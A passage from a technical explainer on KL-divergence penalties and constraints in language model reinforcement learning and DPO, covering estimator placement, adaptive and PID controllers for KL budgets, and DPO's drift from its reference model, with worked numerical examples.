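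Shah and colleagues compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ in the reward and in the loss, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with four values of β from 0.05 to 1. Putting $k_3$ in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every value. Putting $k_1$ in the loss made training unstable at some values for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. The other two combinations were stable, and $k_1$ in the reward gave better final models than $k_3$ in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Both combinations also remained stable when the model generating the responses was several updates behind the one being trained.

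Shah and colleagues also measured drift in one Qwen setup. Forward KL stayed lower with $k_3$ in the loss, as one would expect if the penalty minimises forward KL. The policy's entropy was lower with $k_1$ in the reward. The team says neither measurement explains why one model performed better than the other.

The reverse-KL gradient slightly reduced scores in Liu's experiments and raised them in Shah's. Both teams compared penalties at the same β, which allows different amounts of drift under the two penalties, so their results mix the effect of the penalty's direction with that of its strength. Tang and Munos avoided this by comparing rewards at equal divergence, and they found almost no difference while the model stayed near its reference. The evidence against $k_1$ in the loss and $k_3$ in the reward is much stronger, because the derivations predict both failures and the experiments confirm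 them.

### Reused batches and corrected recipes

The gradients above assume that the samples come from the current policy. A reused batch comes from an earlier sampling policy $\mu$, so each token's penalty must be weighted by $\rho_t$, the probability ratio between the current policy and $\mu$. A penalty in the reward receives this weight automatically, since PPO multiplies the whole advantage by the ratio. GRPO's penalty is a separate term in the loss, and the usual implementation omits the ratio from that term.

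*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* identifies this omission and corrects it by multiplying $k_3$ by the ratio. If the program differentiates the ratio as well, the change also fixes the direction of the KL:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \mu}\big[\nabla(\rho_t\, k_3)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi}\big[\nabla k_3 + k_3\, \nabla \log \pi\big] = \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

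On fresh samples the ratio equals 1, but its gradient is nonzero and supplies the term that a penalty in the loss normally lacks. In the two-token example, the −0.400 from $k_3$ in the loss and the −0.149 from $k_3$ in the reward add up to the correct −0.549. The result is still a per-token gradient, so it leaves out each token's effect on later ones. For fresh samples, the change is equivalent to putting $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss. Shah and colleagues tested this combination, and it outperformed $k_3$ in the loss alone on every task they measured.

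Several open recipes have changed their penalties. DeepSeek, whose GRPO made $k_3$ in the loss popular, adopted an unbiased KL estimate for *DeepSeek-V3.2*. According to Liu and colleagues, the training library OpenRLHF now includes $k_2$ in the loss. So does ProRL, a recipe for long training runs that also periodically replaces the reference policy. Shah and colleagues list the settings that select $k_1$ in the reward in three common libraries, and note that a fourth, Prime-RL, seems to no longer have a KL loss. Two runs described as using "a KL penalty with β = 0.001" may therefore be minimising different divergences, and one that uses $k_1$ in the loss has no working penalty.

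## How is a KL budget enforced as a constraint?

A training algorithm enforces a KL budget by adjusting the weight β on the KL penalty until the measured divergence matches the budget. In theory, this produces the same policy as fixing β at the right value, but in practice β can oscillate, the measurements are noisy, and the algorithm controls only the average divergence over prompts and responses.

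### The constrained problem

With a budget of $D$ nats, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le D$$

The Lagrangian moves the constraint into the objective, with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ as its weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D\big)$$

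For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda D$ does not depend on the policy. The policy that maximises $\mathcal{L}$ is therefore the optimum of the ordinary penalised objective with β = λ, in which each reference probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and renormalised. Substituting this policy, $\pi_\lambda$, into the Lagrangian gives the dual function:

$$g(\lambda) = \lambda \log Z_\lambda + \lambda D, \qquad Z_\lambda = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

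No policy within the budget can earn an average reward above $g(\lambda)$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. For such a policy the bracket in the Lagrangian is zero or negative, so $\mathcal{L}$ is at least as large as its reward, and $g$ is the maximum of $\mathcal{L}$. The derivative of $g$ shows where this upper bound is lowest:

$$g'(\lambda) = D - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

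The bound is lowest when $\pi_\lambda$ uses exactly $D$ nats. It then equals the reward of $\pi_\lambda$, so no other policy within the budget can earn a higher reward. If the budget is large enough for the policy to give only the highest-reward responses, the constraint has no effect and $\lambda$ is zero.

The penalty and the constraint thus share an optimum when β equals the constraint's multiplier, because the average reward is linear in the probabilities, the KL is convex, and the reference policy's KL is strictly below the budget. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the constrained problem has a unique solution of this form when each prompt has its own budget. They also prove that any policy within the budget whose average reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best has a KL of at most $\epsilon/\lambda$ from the optimal policy.

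### A one-nat budget in the three-response example

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. With a budget of 1 nat, the multiplier is about 0.85.

| Budget (nats) | Multiplier | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 1.84 |
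| 2 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 2.55 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

The multiplier is the rate at which the average reward increases with the KL budget. At 1 nat, where the multiplier is 0.85, an extra 0.1 nats raises the average reward from 1.843 to 1.926. This gain of 0.083 is slightly less than 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 because the multiplier falls as the budget grows. The first nat adds 1.44 to the reference policy's reward of 0.40, and the second adds 0.70.

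If all the rewards double, the multiplier for a 1-nat budget doubles to 1.70 and the policy stays the same. With a fixed β, the divergence would rise instead. A developer therefore does not have to retune the budget when the reward scale changes, though the algorithm still has to find the new multiplier.

### Adjusting the penalty toward a target

For a real model, nobody can compute $Z_\lambda$, so algorithms start from a guess and correct it as training proceeds. Schulman and colleagues included one such rule in the PPO paper as an alternative to clipping. It measures KL from the sampling policy, so it controls the size of each update and not total drift. Each update has three steps:

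1. Train on the current batch with the penalty at its present weight β.
2. Measure the average KL between the sampling policy and the updated one.
3. Halve β if the KL is below the target divided by 1.5, double β if it is above 1.5 times the target, and otherwise leave β alone.

With a target of 0.01 nats, β stays the same while the measured KL is between about 0.007 and 0.015. The new β applies only to the next update, so it doesn't correct an update that has already moved the policy too far. Schulman and colleagues saw occasional updates whose KL was far from the target, but found that β adjusted quickly and that its starting value hardly mattered. In their robot tasks, targets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave average scores of 0.68, 0.74 and 0.71. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still uses the same doubling and halving, with a default target of 0.02 and β kept between 0.01 and 5.

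Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to total drift, to make runs with different random seeds comparable. Their controller makes smaller corrections:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D}{D},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K e_t)$$

They set the gain $K$ to 0.1. Suppose the target is 6 nats, which they used when training for vivid description, and the measured divergence is 9 nats. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. This is the largest increase allowed per update, so β takes at least 35 updates to double. PPO's rule can double β in one update, but this makes it much more sensitive to a single noisy measurement.

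Ziegler and colleagues used the controller for some tasks, but for summarisation they fixed β at 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts.

Other researchers have changed the details. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which introduced a library and benchmark for training language models by reinforcement learning, generally used a gain of 0.2. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converter circuits, multiplies β by $e^{\alpha(\mathrm{KL} - D)}$ and keeps it between a minimum and a maximum. The maximum stops β from growing without limit, but if β reaches it while the divergence is still too high, the algorithm can no longer enforce the budget.

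A policy can meet the KL target and still receive less reward than the budget allows. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a small GPT-2 and an automatic sentiment score, for which they could estimate the optimal policy by reweighting many samples from the original model. After training on 2 million continuations, as in their main experiments, the policies received clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL. Longer training largely closed the gap.

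### Dual ascent

These controllers resemble dual ascent, the textbook method for finding a multiplier. Dual ascent alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and moving $\lambda$ in proportion to the violation:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + K_I\,(\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D)\big)$$

The bracketed term is the negative derivative of the dual function, so each step moves toward the lowest upper bound. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that Ziegler's controller makes β follow the path of a Lagrange multiplier. Unlike the update above, the controller clips the error and changes β by a percentage, so β can approach zero but never reach it.

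In the three-response example, suppose the budget is 1 nat, $\lambda$ starts at 1, and training finds the exact optimum for each $\lambda$. The first policy has a KL divergence of 0.68 nats. With a step size $K_I$ of 0.5, $\lambda$ moves to 0.84, 0.853 and 0.849. With a step size of 1, it moves to 0.68, 1.25, 0.64 and 1.39, swinging more widely each time. A usable step size depends on how strongly the divergence responds to $\lambda$, which the developer does not know in advance.

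Real training adds a delay, because the policy makes only partial progress before $\lambda$ changes again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the resulting oscillation using control theory. Dual ascent is integral control, meaning that the multiplier depends on the sum of past violations. When the divergence returns to its budget, the multiplier is still at its peak, so it pushes the divergence far below the budget before the multiplier has time to fall.

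### PID control

Stooke and colleagues add two terms that respond faster. Their method is an adaptation of PID control (proportional, integral and derivative), a standard technique in engineering. Applied to a KL budget, it computes these quantities after each batch:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{KL} - D, \qquad I \leftarrow \max(0,\, I + \Delta), \qquad \partial = \max(0,\, \mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{prev}})$$

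$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D\, \partial\big)$$

The proportional term responds to the current violation, the integral term to accumulated violations, and the derivative term to a rising divergence even before it exceeds the budget. If $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, the method reduces to dual ascent.

Suppose the budget is 10 nats, the divergence has just risen from 11 to 12, and the accumulated violation $I$ is now 32. With $K_P = 0.05$, $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_D = 0.1$, the multiplier is 0.10 + 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.52. If the divergence then falls to 9, the multiplier drops to −0.05 + 0.31 + 0 = 0.26. Under dual ascent, it would have dropped only from 0.32 to 0.31, so the penalty on divergence would have stayed almost as strong.

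The benefit also follows from the equations of motion. If $f$ is the loss, $g$ is now the constraint violation and $z$ holds the policy's parameters, then in continuous time

$$\ddot{z} + \big(\nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g + K_P \nabla g \nabla g^{\top}\big)\,\dot{z} + K_I\, g(z)\, \nabla g = 0$$

This has the form of the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term is the spring, and the bracket is the friction that makes the oscillation die away. Proportional control adds friction without changing where the system comes to rest. If $z$ is the policy's probabilities, the average reward is linear in $z$ and has no curvature, so under dual ascent all the friction comes from the curvature of the KL, multiplied by $\lambda$. A loose budget has a small multiplier and therefore little friction.

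Stooke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that earned reward for reaching goals and incurred a cost for touching hazards. With dual ascent, the cost oscillated or overshot its limit in most environments. Faster integral control removed the oscillation but lowered the reward, because the multiplier jumped between extremes. Proportional control damped the oscillation and kept the reward high over a wide range of $K_I$. They smoothed the proportional and derivative inputs because the cost estimates were noisy.

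The scale of the reward still affects the controller. When Stooke and colleagues made the rewards 10 times larger, the multiplier behaved as if all the gains were a tenth as large. They corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, after which the runs looked almost the same across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

The advantage of PID control may depend on the setup. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method for robots, reports no significant difference between PID control and a standard multiplier method built on TRPO, even after considerable tuning. On one task, PID control had a lower average safety cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64).

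### Minimising KL subject to a reward level

A developer can also reverse the problem, by setting the reward and letting the algorithm find the smallest divergence that achieves it:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \ge R$$

If $\nu$ is the multiplier on the reward constraint, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{\nu r}$. This is the same family of policies as before, with $\nu = 1/\lambda$. In the three-response example, requiring an average reward of 1.84 gives the same policy as the 1-nat budget, with a multiplier of 1.18 nats per unit of reward.

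The reversed form suits a reward that is trustworthy only up to a certain level, because the objective gives no incentive to exceed the target. However, the target may be unreachable, whereas the reference policy always satisfies a KL budget. In the example, no policy can reach an average reward of 3.5, so with that target the multiplier would grow without limit and the KL term would lose all influence.

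### An early test of reward thresholds

Moskovitz and colleagues used this form to limit reward over-optimisation when the reward combines several measures. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset and rewarded it on two measures. METEOR scores how closely the words match those of the real reply, and the intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as "question" or "inform".

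The team evaluated the model on an average of six other automatic measures instead of human ratings. Three measured similarity to the real reply, and three measured variety and length. The team chose these because their average first rose and then fell as training raised either reward, and called the reward values at which it peaked "proxy points". The best pair of values differed from the proxy points for each reward alone because the two rewards are correlated. The team fitted a surface to results from several runs and estimated the best pair as 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

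They then compared five methods, with five random seeds each.

| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a weighted sum of the rewards, with an adaptive KL penalty |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the squared distance of each reward from its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Minimise KL, with each reward at or above its proxy point |
| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted sum, with each reward at or below its proxy point |
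| ξ-PPO | Minimise KL, with each reward equal to its proxy point |

The two methods that minimised KL had the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO scoring slightly higher. Under μ-PPO, the intent reward kept rising past its threshold, whereas ξ-PPO allows a negative multiplier that pushes an excessive reward back down. ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO when the team trained both for three times as long. To make the comparison fair, the team gave PPO and PPO-SAT ten preliminary runs to choose their reward weights, the same number used to find the proxy points.

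The thresholds had to be accurate. When they were 10% too low, the score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. When they were 10% too high, the model over-optimised both rewards and the score was worse, because of how the team combined the objectives. To stabilise training, they bounded each multiplier with a function that cannot exceed 1, and gave the KL term a weight of 2 minus the sum of the two bounded multipliers. If the model cannot reach either threshold, both bounded multipliers approach 1 and the KL weight approaches zero.

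The multipliers remained unstable in some runs. All-PPO, which rewards the model for raising scores that its constraints limit, performed worse than the other constrained methods. In one of its runs, the multipliers and rewards oscillated wildly, and averaging over several runs can hide this. The team also had to reduce momentum in the multiplier updates and measure violations from actual rewards, because the value model's early predictions were inaccurate.

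The experiment shows that thresholds can work when someone knows roughly where the reward stops being useful, but finding that point required the evaluation score. A later version searched for the thresholds within a single run and performed well, but it still had to query the evaluation repeatedly. The model and task were small, and no people judged the results.

### When the multiplier does not settle

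A penalty and a constraint are equivalent when training can choose any set of probabilities. A network with a fixed number of parameters cannot represent every policy, and its training problem is not concave, so the equivalence can fail. Suppose a network can represent only three policies, which use 0, 1 and 2 nats and earn rewards of 0.4, 1.0 and 2.0. With a budget of 1 nat, the 1-nat policy is the best choice, but no fixed penalty selects it. The 2-nat policy scores highest for any β below 0.8, and the 0-nat policy for any β above 0.8. Dual ascent would switch between these two and use 1 nat on average, but the final model would either use twice the budget or be no better than the reference.

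Oscillation is possible even without this problem. The standard guarantee for these methods applies to the average of all the policies and multipliers during training, but developers release the last policy. The simplest example is a game in which one player chooses $u$ to maximise $uv$ and the other chooses $v$ to minimise it. The solution is $u = v = 0$, but simultaneous gradient steps of size $\alpha$ make the players spiral slowly away from it, with each step multiplying their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$.

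*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) proves that the last policy in training converges. The method maximises reward minus a fixed KL penalty, subject to minimum scores on measures such as safety. It is "optimistic" in that it first predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses those predictions to update both. If the policy can assign any probabilities to responses, the distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. When a neural network represents the policy, it converges only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in each update. The proof also requires assumptions about how smoothly the policy changes with its parameters.

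In their language model experiment, only the multiplier update is optimistic. It replaces the latest gradient $g_t$, which is the constraint violation, with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. If the violation falls from 3 to 1, the update uses −1, so the multiplier starts to fall while the constraint is still violated. Apart from a constant, these steps add up to the sum of all violations plus the latest one. The rule is therefore proportional-integral control with equal gains, applied to the logarithm of the multiplier.

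Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with two responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The constraint limits the first response to a probability of 0.3, which is also its probability under the reference policy, and the KL coefficient is 0.05. With step sizes of 0.6, the standard method oscillates without converging, while the optimistic method converges. However, much of the difficulty comes from the step size. In a linear approximation around the solution, simultaneous standard updates converge when both step sizes are below about 0.24.

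The larger experiment has the same limitation. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness under a safety constraint, and chose step sizes large enough to destabilise the standard method. The optimistic version satisfied the constraint and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. The evaluation used the same reward and safety models as the training, so the higher scores show better optimisation but not necessarily better responses. The experiment also doesn't show how much optimism helps at ordinary step sizes.

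### Noisy measurements and average limits

A controller can enforce only the divergence it measures. If the log-ratio of individual responses has a standard deviation of 5 nats, the batch average has a standard error of 0.16 nats with 1,024 responses and 0.88 nats with 32. Derivative control is especially sensitive to this noise because it responds to the difference between two estimates. Bias is worse than noise because it makes the controller consistently enforce the wrong budget. In the earlier two-token example, $k_2$ overestimated the reverse KL by 44%, so a controller using it would increase the penalty even if the policy was on target.

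The controller also needs a penalty whose gradient pulls the policy back. If the program puts $k_1$ in the loss, the penalty's average gradient is zero, so raising β only adds noise. The violation would continue, and the controller would keep raising β.

Even an accurate controller usually limits only the average divergence over all prompts. Suppose half of the prompts are like the three-response example, and on the other half every response earns the same reward. Changing the policy on the second half gains no reward, so an average budget of 1 nat allows 2 nats on the first half. Response C then has a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.53. Giving each prompt its own budget would prevent this but would require a multiplier for each prompt. The divergence for a single prompt is also an average over responses, so it can stay small even when the probability of a rare response changes by a large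 factor.

In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) provide unusually detailed evidence of how multipliers behave in language model training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to decide whether to ask for clarification before answering an ambiguous request. Their budget limits the average number of questions the model asks, and they control KL separately with a fixed penalty. Before this training, the model asked an average of 0.86 questions per problem.

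| Budget (questions per problem) | Multiplier during training | Questions asked in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Not reported | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | Rose early and stayed positive | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | Rose early and stayed positive | 0.78 and 0.72 in two runs |
| 1.0 | Positive only at times | 0.86 and 1.07 in two runs |
| 1.5 and 2.0 | Near zero throughout | Not reported |

The multipliers stayed positive when the budget was tight and near zero when it was loose, as the theory predicts. But their values don't give the trade-off between reward and question cost in the original units, because the team rescaled both to the same variance before combining them.

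The budgets did not always hold after training. The model with a budget of 0.25 met it on the validation problems but asked an average of 0.42 questions on the test problems, and one run with a budget of 1.0 also exceeded it by a statistically significant margin. The algorithm enforced the budget only on the training problems and with random sampling, whereas the model always chose its most likely token in the test. Rajput and Vogelstein say that their batches of 32 conversations made the multiplier updates unstable and probably contributed to the differences between runs. A policy could also exceed a KL budget after training, because its divergence may be higher on other prompts than on the training prompts.

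### What developers constrain now

Several later methods apply explicit constraints to something other than KL. Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues, maximises a helpfulness reward while keeping a learned measure of harm below a threshold, and it updates the policy and the multiplier together. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) instead uses the closed form of the optimal policy to find the multipliers before training the policy. Li and colleagues note that this is efficient, but that a real network may be unable to reach the policy the closed form assumes. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) constrains how often a model expresses each of several perspectives and keeps the usual KL penalty in the objective.

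Li's, Rajput's and Dierking's methods still use KL as a penalty with a fixed coefficient, so they limit drift only implicitly. According to Lambert, common practice has also moved from adaptive controllers back to a small fixed β, or to no KL penalty. The widely used training library TRL once included Ziegler's controller, but a rewrite of the library removed it, and the open-instruct library now uses a fixed β of 0.05.

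## Does direct preference optimisation keep the model near its reference?

DPO does not reliably keep the model near its reference. Its loss compares how training has changed the probabilities of two responses, without measuring a KL divergence. DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when there is unlimited preference data on every possible response, but with a real dataset the model can move far from the reference on text that the dataset does not contain.

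### From the optimal policy to a loss

RLHF trains a reward model on preference pairs and then trains the policy against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the two steps. They started from the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalised objective, rearranged to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

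They then used the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons in which the chance that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference in reward:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The normalising total $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference. The policy in training takes the place of $\pi^*$, which leaves

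$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad L^{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h)\big]$$

where the average is over the pairs in the dataset. For each pair, the program needs four log-probabilities. Two of them come from the frozen reference, so it can compute them once and store them.

The gradient raises $\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. The sigmoid factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy separates the two responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

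### What β controls

In DPO, β sets how far the log-ratios must move to fit a preference of a given strength. If 80% of people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, and the loss is lowest when the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, $h$, is $1.39/\beta$. The odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ are then four times those in the reference model at β = 1, and $4^{10}$ times, or about a million times, at β = 0.1.

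In DPO, a smaller β lets the model move further from its reference, as it does with a KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model, and *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DPO as KL regularisation of strength β. These descriptions are accurate for the ideal optimum, but during training β acts only on the ratio between the two responses in each pair.

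### Probability can move to unseen responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. C is 50 tokens of gibberish, and the reference gives each token a probability of 0.01, so C has a probability of $10^{-100}$. The dataset contains one pair, in which a labeller preferred B to A, and β is 1.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Reverse KL (nats) |
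|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.6 | 0.4 | $10^{-100}$ | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | about 0 | 0.071 | 0.55 |
| Policy 2 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.071 | 228 |

Policy 2 writes gibberish 99% of the time, yet its loss is as low as Policy 1's, because B is nine times as likely as A under both policies. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) argue more generally that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor leaves $h$ unchanged, so the loss does not determine where the rest of the probability goes.

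The training objective doesn't favour Policy 2 either. If each response had its own adjustable logit, every step would raise B's logit, lower A's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. But in a network, responses share parameters, so an update on A and B also changes the logits of responses that resemble them in some way.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three equally likely responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the data compare only the middle response with one of the outer ones, and people prefer the middle one. The update lowers the weight on the rejected response's feature and raises the weight on the other, which favours the unseen response most. Once each weight has changed by 1, the unseen response has a probability of 0.67, the preferred one 0.24 and the rejected one 0.09. Both responses in the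 data have become less likely, a pattern several teams have observed in real DPO training. This extrapolation is useful if the unseen response is the best of the three, but harmful otherwise.

### When every preference looks certain

DPO can also fail to keep the model near its reference on responses in the data. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a pair of responses where everyone prefers the same one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of β.

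The loss $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$ keeps falling as $h$ grows and never reaches a minimum. A larger β only makes the loss small at a lower $h$. The loss falls to 0.01 at $h = 4.6$ when β is 1, and at $h = 46$ when β is 0.1.

Preference labels often look unanimous when the sample is small. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single label always looks unanimous. RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits such data and its reward gaps stay finite, which gives the KL penalty a finite reward to balance. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses the benefit of this regularisation.

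Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to what the method maximises. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO and RLHF both maximise the average of $\log(q/(1-q))$, where $q$ is the probability that people prefer a response to an alternative. On that scale, going from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth slightly more than going from 0.5 to 0.9. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the average of $q$ itself, minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\tau$. The resulting loss is

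$$L^{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target for a unanimous pair is $h = 5$, and the loss pushes the policy back if $h$ exceeds this. If labels for the pair are split 80 to 20, the loss is lowest at $h = 3$.

IPO's coefficient thus has a real effect on each pair. But the IPO loss also depends only on $h$, so it is the same for Policies 1 and 2. Jiang and colleagues propose adding a term that rewards high probability on the data used to train the reference. This term approximates a forward-KL penalty and needs no new samples from the policy. It would penalise Policy 2 for moving probability away from A and B.

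### What the data must cover

Song and colleagues work out how much the data must contain for DPO to succeed. They assume that the responses in the data come from the reference policy. Their condition, global coverage, requires a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every response and every policy that training could produce. If it holds, DPO's shortfall from the optimal penalised score is at most of the order of $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the mean squared error of the rewards implied by the policy, measured on the reference's responses.

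For language, $C$ can be enormous. GPT-2 has roughly $10^{113}$ possible responses of 24 tokens, so at least one has a reference probability of roughly $10^{-113}$ or less. If training could produce a policy that always wrote that response, $C$ would have to be at least roughly $10^{113}$.

If global coverage fails, a policy can fit the data well and still be far from the reference. In the proof, the reference gives probability to only two of three responses, and the rewards implied by the policy are slightly too low on both. If each is too low by 0.01 and β = 0.1, the policy gives the two responses a total probability of $e^{-0.1}$, which leaves 9.5% for the third. The reverse KL is then infinite, because the reference gives the third response zero probability. A real reference model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite but could still be very large.

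RLHF needs only local coverage, which applies the same condition to policies within a certain KL of the reference. It can rely on this weaker condition because it penalises divergence on the policy's own samples. Any policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective must have gained enough reward to pay for its divergence. If the reward model's outputs lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the gain is at most $2R'$, and so

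$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under an explicit KL penalty can diverge from the reference by at most 20 nats. DPO has no such limit because its implied reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, has no upper bound on responses outside the training data.

### Adding a measured KL term

Song's team used this analysis to develop hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which trains on the DPO loss plus $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and estimates the KL from responses that the policy generates during training. These responses need no labels, so HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a value model. The method starts from a constraint of $2R'/\beta$ nats, but $R'$ is unknown, so the developer sets $\lambda$ by hand and the limit on the KL remains implicit.

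The team compared the two methods on Reddit post summaries of at most 53 tokens, using three random seeds. They calculated win rates from GPT-4's judgments.

| Model size and method | Win rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

After a single pass through the data, DPO's divergence from the reference was at least 0.8 nats per token for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger one. HyPO reduced this by 40% and 29%, respectively, and produced better summaries, although PPO still had a higher win rate in a comparable setup. HyPO also drifted less than DPO after five passes.

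For general chat, the team trained the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

### A penalty that grows faster than KL

Even a low measured KL doesn't rule out large changes in the probability of rare responses. A policy can raise a response's probability from about two in a million to one in ten with a KL of only 1 nat. If the reward model is wrong about that response, the error will hardly ever show up in the data.

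Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure this risk with a coverage coefficient, the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's own samples. For the policy just described, it is about 5,700. The number of preference pairs needed to judge a policy accurately grows in proportion to this coefficient, which can be huge when the KL is small. The coefficient equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence:

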